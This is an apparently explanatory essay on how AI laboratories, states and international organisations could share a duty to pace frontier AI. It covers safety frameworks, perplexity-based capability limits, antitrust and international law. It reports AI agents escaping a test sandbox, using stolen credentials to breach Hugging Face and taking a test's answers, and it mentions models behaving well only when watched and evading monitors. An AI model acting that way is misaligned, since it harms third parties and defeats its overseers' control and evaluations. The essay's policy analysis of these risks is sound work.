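# Dividing the duty of restraint in AI between laboratories, states and international organisations

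## What does it mean for laboratories and states to share a duty of restraint?

Sharing a duty of restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) means settling in advance what companies, governments and international organisations must each do, so that a dangerous system does not go ahead merely because each assumed another would stop it. All three have faced calls to hold back dangerous AI development, but they control different things. The small number of companies that train the most capable AI systems decide what to train and whether to sell it. Governments make the laws under which those companies work, and can compel or forbid actions mostly within their own borders. International organisations give governments a place to agree on common rules, but generally have only the powers that their member states give them.

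Restraint means choosing, or being legally required, to delay training, using or releasing an AI system, to do so only under certain conditions, or not to do so at all. It can range from a delay of a few weeks to a permanent ban. Most proposals from 2026 concern a mild form called pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

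### Where in its life someone can hold a model back

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has yet reached. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next, so a duty that applies to "frontier models" applies to different models as the field advances. The companies and institutes that train these models are called laboratories, or developers.

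A laboratory can first exercise restraint before training, by postponing or cancelling the run. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed the start of its next training run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. At this stage no dangerous system exists to be stolen or misused, but nobody yet knows quite what the model will be able to do. During training, staff can test intermediate versions and then pause, change or abandon the run. Outsiders can judge those decisions only if they have access to the training process.

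The next stage where restraint matters is internal deployment, a laboratory's use of a model for its own work before or without public release. Nolan (2026) recounts in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed-off internal test environment. They then used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and took the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. One of the two was an unreleased research system, so a rule about release would not have applied to it. Restraint in internal use can also mean keeping a new model away from AI research for a time. Anthropic has promised to do this for 14 days after training each new frontier model, a promise that Häggström (2026) calls lame in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic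 is willing to pace the frontier*.

At release, a developer can delay a model or limit who can use it. Nolan reports that US officials forced OpenAI to do both with GPT-5.6 after finding capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer can also restrict a model after release, as Anthropic did when it suspended both models for several weeks to comply with export controls, then restored access. A company can suspend a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies once users have downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

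In these examples, the company made the early choices alone and the government forced the late ones. A handful of cases is weak evidence, but the pattern is unsurprising because officials can see a product launch but little of a training run.

### Three kinds of duty and two ways to get them wrong

People often use "responsible" to mean three different things. Suppose four flats share a gas boiler, and the owners agree that the ground-floor owner will have it serviced every October. That task, assigned in advance, is her responsibility. In November she must show the others the engineer's certificate and explain any fault, which is accountability for performing the task. If the boiler leaks and poisons a lodger, a court will decide who pays, which is liability for harm. These three do not always go together. If she neglects the boiler but by luck nobody is harmed, she has failed in her responsibility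 and must answer for it, but she owes no damages. The court may also hold the manufacturer liable for a leak that happens even though she did everything right.

The first two matter more for the most dangerous AI systems than for boilers. Liability may make a company careful beforehand, but compensation comes after the harm, and some of the harms under discussion are too large for any company to pay for.

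A gap is a decision or a harm for which no actor has an enforceable duty. In the building, nobody has agreed to test the gas alarm on the shared staircase. A law that covered only released AI models would leave a gap at internal deployment, where a laboratory might behave well but nobody could require it to.

An overlap exists when two actors hold the same duty. If two owners are both responsible for the boiler, they may pay for two engineers or give them contradictory instructions. Worse, each may assume that the other has called an engineer, so the boiler goes unserviced, just as it would under a gap, where neither owner has the duty. Similarly, a laboratory might cut back its own safety test because a government agency will run one, while the agency relies on the laboratory's results. Duplication can help, since two independent tests catch more errors than one, but it becomes a problem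 when each party treats the other's test as the main one.

Under a back-up duty, both parties have a responsibility, but the second must act only if the first fails. For example, if there is no service certificate by 1 December, the owner upstairs must call an engineer and send the bill downstairs. This works only if the owner upstairs can find out whether the service took place. In AI agreements, a back-up duty therefore requires verification, which means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping its word.

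### How the question became practical in 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,386. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competitive pressure discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing.

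The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause rather than a pause itself. Company employees asked a national government, and through it other countries, for tools that did not yet exist, but they did not assign a duty to anyone. The signatories' personal comments also differ on who should move first. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped laboratories would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Shengjia Zhao of Meta thought the effort could work only internationally, and that a bad implementation could make matters worse.

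On 12 September, Amodei went further and called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In January, as Puel (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, he had argued that slowing down was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. He now gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so,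 but he did not want training to halt.

Three rival executives endorsed the essay the day it was published, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes the laboratory SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed early in the afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed in the evening, with the reservation that "the details need working through". Musk and Hassabis endorsed only the general direction, while Altman went further and promised, in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), that OpenAI too would give independent evaluators employee-like access.

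### Amodei's three steps and what each needs from above

The first step, which any company can take alone, is to admit embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic immediately committed to this step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reported that the work had begun and that the White House had backed similar steps in its Accord on Super Intelligence.

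This step appears to need nothing from government. Amodei nevertheless called on governments to require it of other frontier companies, citing a precedent from banking, where supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's staff. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the laboratory's own funders pay them as much as its engineers, their independence is doubtful, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at the laboratory. Karpf concludes that monitoring of this kind does not work without government force. That may be too strong, since evaluators who are there by invitation can still notice and report things. But he is right about the kind of duty involved, because a company that can withdraw access whenever it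 likes has taken on a responsibility for which nobody outside can yet hold it to account.

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They need government for this step because the agreement may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to improve products more slowly can look like such an agreement. Amodei wrote that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days after the essay, Altman replied that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation.

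On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built almost entirely from the executives' public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs argue that no waiver exists, that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency compelled the conduct. They treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The filing does not settle the law, but the case shows that, without a government decision, a laboratory that tries to meet a shared duty of restraint may face a claim for treble damages for doing so.

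Amodei acknowledges a further limit on the second step. If companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese developers, those developers will overtake them. How much this matters depends on how much time safety work needs. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that many years are necessary and that the US lead is much shorter than that, so international coordination is probably unavoidable. If Lifland is right, companies could carry out the first two steps perfectly and still gain far less time than safety work needs.

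In the third step, governments seek agreement between democracies and authoritarian states, above all China. According to ABC News, Amodei ranks the possible agreements by difficulty. He considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. In this step, unlike the other two, no actor stands above the governments, so if they want an international body to set standards or check compliance, they have to create or empower it themselves.

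Amodei does not insist that the steps happen in order, so everyone can wait. The July signatories had looked to the US government to act. On the night of 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Nobody had an enforceable legal duty to go first, and in practice the situation resembled that of the two owners and the boiler.

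A possible remedy is a shared restraint framework, in which laboratories, states and international organisations each have duties that follow from one set of agreed limits. Suppose they all agreed that no model may take over a given share of AI research until it has passed a given safety test. The laboratory would then have to measure that share and stop in time. The state might have to compel a laboratory that did not stop, and make it lawful for competitors to stop together. An international organisation might have to show each state that the others were doing the same. The idea of a shared duty depends on whether one agreed limit can determine what each actor must do, with every decision assigned to exactly one of them.

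## What restraint can a laboratory exercise on its own?

A laboratory can hold back its own model at any stage without asking anyone's permission. It also knows more about the model than any government does, especially early on, when nobody outside the company has seen it.

### What only the laboratory knows

A laboratory's first decision about a particular model is whether to train it and at what scale. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards it for outputs that score well, such as working code. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining scores help to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Staff therefore have some idea of what they are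 building before outsiders know that a run has begun. OpenAI had tracked such a score since at least 2019 but made it public only in November 2026, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

The laboratory decides which abilities to test for, how hard to try to draw them out, and whether the test machines are connected to the internet. It also holds the partly trained versions of the model and the training records, which outside testers can see only by invitation or under a legal power. This access matters more as models get better at recognising tests, because a model may then behave well only during tests. The laboratory can at least compare test results with the model's behaviour during training.

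A laboratory's engineers know which attacks got past safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests and monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They also know what each safeguard costs and how much usefulness is lost. A government can demand a result, but it would struggle to specify the method. Once a model is in internal use, only the laboratory can say how much of its research the model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that models help researchers turn ideas into working results but do not yet drive a research programme, a claim that outsiders have little means of checking.

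Security of the weights is a partial exception. The laboratory controls who can copy them, but a government's intelligence services may know more about who is trying to steal them. A theft can undo every other restraint, because the thief is not bound by the company's promises. The laboratory's advantage in knowledge shrinks at release and withdrawal, because customers and officials can try the product themselves. The laboratory still has the usage records, and it can usually cut off access faster than a court could order it to.

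### Why release is too late

The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models. California's attorney general, who sued the company on 16 November, alleges that hundreds of agents (copies of a model that act on their own) escaped containment in July and attacked Hugging Face for more than two days. According to The Rupture Brief, the attorney general also alleges in the suit that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing. A separate breach on 19 July affected OpenAI's own infrastructure during evaluations called ExploitGym, according to a short company report linked in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026).

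The count of 80 is an allegation that no court has yet tested. But even a single escape is enough to argue against relying on release decisions, because it shows that testing a model is already a way of using it. To learn whether a model can break into computers, testers have to give it tools, a target and a reason to try. If the containment fails, the model reaches the outside world before the company has decided whether it is safe to sell.

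Restraint that might have helped Hugging Face comes earlier. A laboratory can run the test on machines with no route to the internet, run fewer copies at once, use a monitor that halts them, or postpone the test until the containment is ready. These are all engineering and scheduling decisions made inside the company.

### What the companies have promised in advance

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written safety framework that sets out which safeguards particular AI capabilities require. Each framework contains some promises that apply regardless of what anyone else does and some that depend on what rivals do.

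Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 to separate the two kinds. Anthropic promises unconditionally to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of its safety goals. It also promises to delay developing and releasing a dangerous model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a lead over its competitors. The policy also lists measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take, but Anthropic does not promise to take all of them alone.

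The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When a model reaches the "High" level in one of these fields, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it must also have them during development. But OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

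Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews from external launches to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It had written in the previous version, in February 2025, that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

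So the firmest promises are to assess and report, while the promises to stop can lapse if rivals do not stop too. None of the three companies makes its restraint conditional on a law. But each decides for itself whether a rival's conduct has released it from a promise, which is a weakness because the company stands to gain from deciding that it has. The frameworks still give worried employees a text to cite, and a company that has to announce a relaxation may hesitate to make it. Amodei's broadest promise is that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That promise makes no exception for rivals' conduct, but it sets no threshold either.

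### The delays of autumn 2026

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks in response to a standard it had recently set for itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the next generation of models would need better alignment and security than Anthropic then had. The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), no incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

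Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on their later training anyway. RogerDearnaley replies, in effect, that Anthropic is also making other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Both may be right. Outsiders can hardly distinguish a delay that sets a company back from a convenient gap in its schedule, which is one reason for embedded evaluators.

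OpenAI's pause came earlier and seems to have been broader. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that in September the company had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside verifier or government overseer.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time such measures gain by simulating how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of AI research. The forecasters compare when the simulation reaches certain capabilities with and without a given measure. Because the inputs are very uncertain, they use wide distributions and report the median. They estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

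Anthropic's six-week delay sets capabilities back by only an estimated 2 to 3 days because it applies to one training run and not to research. Staff keep looking for better training methods with help from existing models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. If the security team needed six weeks to protect the weights, the delay provided them, but the estimate leaves out that benefit because it measures only when capabilities arrive.

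Anthropic's other measure, the 14-day wait before a new model may help with capabilities research, does better in the same simulation because it applies to every new model. If it lasted throughout the period of rapid acceleration, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and found 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. They explain that researchers lose little while they wait because the model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. The two sets of results agree fairly well, but they come from the same model of AI progress, so an error in it would affect both.

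Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for itself, as an experiment. The difference roughly indicates how much restraint one company thinks it can exercise when its rivals have promised none. Even the longer period falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing could provide.

### A common limit measured by prediction

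A capability limit is a measured level of capability that developers agree not to pass until they have met a stated safety condition. Pachocki (2026) proposed the best-known version so far in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. His measure is perplexity, which describes how well a pretrained model predicts text it did not see in training, with a lower score meaning better prediction.

A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. To score the model, take the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm of each, average them and reverse the sign:

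log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is *e* raised to that number. Researchers also call the log-perplexity the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss.

Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −2.08 and −1.39. Their average is −1.39, so the log-perplexity is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

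OpenAI measures its models on its internal code, which it keeps out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) adds what Pachocki associates with the first figure. The perplexities in the third column follow from the values in the second if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

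| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Next window | about 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown; Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" |

The steps look small, but the loss has been falling faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A developer would need nearly three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

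Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Further limits would follow. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki names neither the first limit nor a date for it. Pachocki expects surprises in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, which people have sometimes mistaken for the proposed limit.

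The simplest objection is that scores from different laboratories are not comparable, because laboratories cut text into tokens with different programs, called tokenisers. In the example above, the model gave a line of four tokens a probability of 1/256. If another laboratory's tokeniser cut the same line into eight tokens, and its model gave the line the same probability, the average would be over eight tokens instead of four. The log-perplexity would be 0.69 and the perplexity 2. The second model would seem far better although it had predicted the line equally well. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, according to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. A naive comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

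OpenAI staff quickly replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they appear to be right. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens gives the two models in the example the same score. But the models also have to be tested on the same text, and at present each company uses its own code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. The third party would have to keep the dataset from the laboratories, since a model trained on the test text would predict it very well.

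### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Because each company tests on its own code, only the slopes of the curves are comparable. He then set out three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A company can shift the number by changing how it trains or how it formats the test. And if pretraining is capped, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

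As evidence for the first drawback, he compares several OpenAI models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, where higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical loss but are 22 points apart on the capability index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third on the index. OpenAI's own curve supports Kaplan here. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scores hardly better on that curve than GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would therefore have permitted most of what OpenAI built until the end of 2025.

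Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that the capability of open models at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as that of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it does, particularly once a cap has pushed every laboratory towards methods the cap doesn't restrict.

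Gaming is harder to judge. Larsen and colleagues imagine a company that trains an extremely capable model never to use the letter Z. The model then assigns the first Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might disagree about whether a new training objective or an odd tokeniser also counted as gaming. A limit on trained models can also create an overhang, which is progress that a laboratory has made but not yet used, because researchers remain free to find better methods. If the limit is lifted or someone steals the methods, capabilities could jump. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman concludes that limiting models is the wrong approach and that it would be better to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

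Larsen and colleagues accept most of these objections and still favour the limit. Companies can add other standards to an incomplete one, and an overhang does net harm only if the harm from the later jump outweighs the benefit of the time gained. This seems the better judgement, provided that nobody treats perplexity as a sufficient measure. Pachocki himself wrote of "other measurements" and listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's problems. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. The two scientists disagree more about what to measure than about the aim. Neither approach settles what happens if a laboratory refuses to stop, and Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether it has stopped.

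### What one company cannot achieve

In July, more than 1,100 AI workers asked Washington for help with pacing. One criticism was that they wanted the government to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) finds some merit in this criticism. Each company can stop, but it may not have reason to stop alone, as an invented example shows.

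Laboratories A and B compete for a market worth 10. Each can proceed with its next model now or wait until it has finished its safety work. If they make the same choice, they share the market equally. If only one proceeds, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each laboratory that proceeds also adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table gives A's average result, then B's.

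| | B waits | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 5, 5 | 1.6, 6.4 |
| **A proceeds** | 6.4, 1.6 | 3, 3 |

When A alone proceeds, for example, it has an 80% chance of getting 8, which is worth 6.4. A does better by proceeding whether B waits (6.4 against 5) or proceeds (3 against 1.6). B reasons in the same way, so both proceed and get 3, although both would have preferred to wait and get 5. Neither has to be reckless or doubt the danger for this to happen, because the figures already include the 40% chance of disaster.

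The result depends on how bad each company thinks a disaster would be. If each counted it as a loss of more than 7 on top of the lost market, waiting would be the better choice whatever the other did. Anyone who expects a disaster to kill large numbers of people would presumably count it as far worse than that. But a company that thinks proceeding adds only 2 percentage points to the risk, rather than 20, would wait only if it counted the loss as more than 142. Competitive pressure is therefore strongest when companies believe, or persuade themselves, that the risk is small.

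A company may also believe that the world is safer if it builds advanced AI first. RogerDearnaley takes Anthropic's position to be that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic hurries and 60% when anyone else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But every laboratory can make this argument about itself. Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, though OpenAI's framework has an exception that allows this.

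Amodei's answer to the problem in the table is what he calls the Race to the Top, in which responsible conduct spreads because it benefits the companies that adopt it. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the table, a laboratory would choose to wait if the reputation it gained by waiting were worth more than 1.4. Reputation could plausibly be enough for a practice that requires little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. It is much less likely to be enough for a long delay, since US companies are, by Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's approach leads others to race for superintelligence as well as for safety, which is a bad trade if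 even the best safety practice is inadequate.

The laboratories could instead promise each other to wait. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have a developer pause certain work whenever its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work too, until adequate precautions were in place. In the voluntary version, only public pressure would enforce the pauses. A promise alone does not change the figures in the table, so if A believes that B will wait, A still gains 1.4 by proceeding. A penalty of more than 1.4 for breaking the promise would outweigh this gain, but neither laboratory has the authority to impose one on the other.

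## What do states owe when private companies build the dangerous system?

Unlike rival laboratories, a state can fine a laboratory that breaks a promise to wait. But whether the state owes other countries a duty to restrain companies depends on international law, which states made mainly to govern their dealings with each other.

### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty binds the states that join it. Companies such as OpenAI cannot join one, and a treaty between governments does not ordinarily give them duties. Instead, the governments promise each other to control what companies do, and each keeps its promise by passing a law. The Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, for example, requires member states to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials. In Britain, a company that pays such a bribe may be prosecuted under the Bribery Act 2010. If Britain had no such law, Britain would be in breach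 of the convention, not the company.

Some treaties give rights or duties directly to companies. Many investment treaties let companies bring claims against states, and the Montreal Convention of 1999 sets out what airlines owe when a passenger dies. States could write an AI treaty in the same way, though they would probably still rely on national courts to apply it.

Treaties usually reach private companies through national law, which can fail in two ways. A state may join a treaty but pass a weak law or neglect to enforce it, and laboratories in states that don't join are unaffected. An agreed limit on AI would therefore require both a commitment between states and national laws for companies, and those laws could come to differ from what the states agreed.

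### When a company's act counts as the state's

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a body of lawyers that the UN General Assembly elects, completed its articles on state responsibility. They are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as an accurate statement of customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states follow them and accept them as law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it, meaning conduct that legally counts as the state's own, breaches one of its international obligations.

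Four of the grounds for attribution matter for AI. Article 4 covers the state's own organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces. Article 5 covers other bodies that the law empowers to exercise public authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison. Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own.

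| Ground | Independent laboratory | Military contractor | State-run project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ (Article 4) | No | No, unless it depends completely on the state | Yes, if it belongs to a ministry or the armed forces |
| Public authority (Article 5) | Only if a law gives it a public power, such as certifying other companies' models | Only for public powers it exercises, such as guarding prisoners, and not for writing software | Possibly, if it is a separate state-owned company with such powers |
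| Instruction or control (Article 8) | Only for particular acts that officials order or direct | Yes, for operations that the ministry orders or directs | Yes, if the state uses its ownership to direct the act |
| Adoption (Article 11) | Only if the state later makes the act its own | The same | Rarely needed |

The test for control is strict. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice accepted that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels and helped select their targets. But it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because the evidence did not show that American officials had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. A government that licenses a laboratory, invests in it and buys its products has far less control over it than the United States had over the contras. The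 Hugging Face break-in happened during a test that OpenAI was running for its own purposes, so on the known facts it was not an act of the United States.

When US officials forced OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 and limit who could use it, the restriction was probably an act of the state, even though OpenAI's staff carried it out. The rules for attributing conduct to a state tend to cover a government's intervention but not its inaction.

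Under Article 7, a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. But according to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to private parties, such as contractors, does not generally take on the risk that those parties will carry them out unlawfully. Suppose a defence ministry wants a map of a foreign computer network, and the AI agents that do the mapping also shut down a hospital. If soldiers were operating the agents, the shutdown would be the state's act, but if a contractor was operating them, lawyers could argue about whether the shutdown was incidental to the job or clearly outside it. This gives states a bad incentive to contract out their riskiest work, because doing so can reduce their legal exposure.

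A state does not adopt private conduct simply by approving of it. After students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the original attack to Iran, but it did attribute the continuing occupation, because Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it and decided to prolong it. A government that merely praised a laboratory's reckless experiment would not be responsible for it on this ground, but one that took over a hijacked network and kept using it might be.

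A government laboratory staffed by civil servants is the easiest case for attribution, because everything they do in their official capacity is the state's act. But Article 2 also requires a breach of an international obligation. No treaty in force limits the training of frontier models, so a state that trains a dangerous one does not breach any specific treaty commitment.

### The duty to take reasonable care

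A state can also be responsible for its own failure to restrain a private actor. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable measures to prevent serious harm by actors under its control or jurisdiction. The duty builds on *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice's first case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The Court held in 1949 that control of territory does not by itself prove that a government knows what happens there. But it found that Albania watched that stretch of coast so closely that nobody could have mined it without its knowledge. Albania should therefore have warned the approaching ships, and it did nothing. The Court held that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

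*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river bordering Argentina, which Argentina feared would cause pollution. The International Court of Justice found that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and to be vigilant in enforcing them against public and private operators. Where an industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, the state must ensure that its environmental impact is assessed before it begins, and must keep monitoring the effects afterwards. The Court held that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations by authorising the mills without first informing the joint river commission, as a treaty required. It found no substantive breach, because Argentina had not proved that the mill then operating was causing unlawful pollution.

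The duty requires effort, so a state that makes sensible rules and enforces them has not broken it if an accident still happens. The Court explained this most fully in 2007, when it considered Serbia's responsibility for the massacre at Srebrenica. It did not attribute the genocide to Serbia, but it held that Serbia had failed to use its influence over the Bosnian Serb forces to try to prevent it. Serbia could not escape responsibility by arguing that its efforts might have failed. The duty arose as soon as Serbia learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, and Serbia's close links with those forces required it to do more than a distant state.

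How much care a state must take also depends on the danger. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, an international tribunal described due diligence as a variable standard, which becomes stricter for riskier activities and can change as knowledge improves. The Commission's separate 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm count both a low probability of disaster and a high probability of lesser harm as risks. Including low-probability disasters matters for AI because the worst outcomes under discussion may be unlikely in any single training run.

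### Would it cover a training run?

Suppose a laboratory based in Canada plans a training run in a Norwegian data centre. The AI agents it trains might escape during testing and disable hospital networks in Kenya. Experts' estimates of the chance of this range from one in ten to one in ten thousand.

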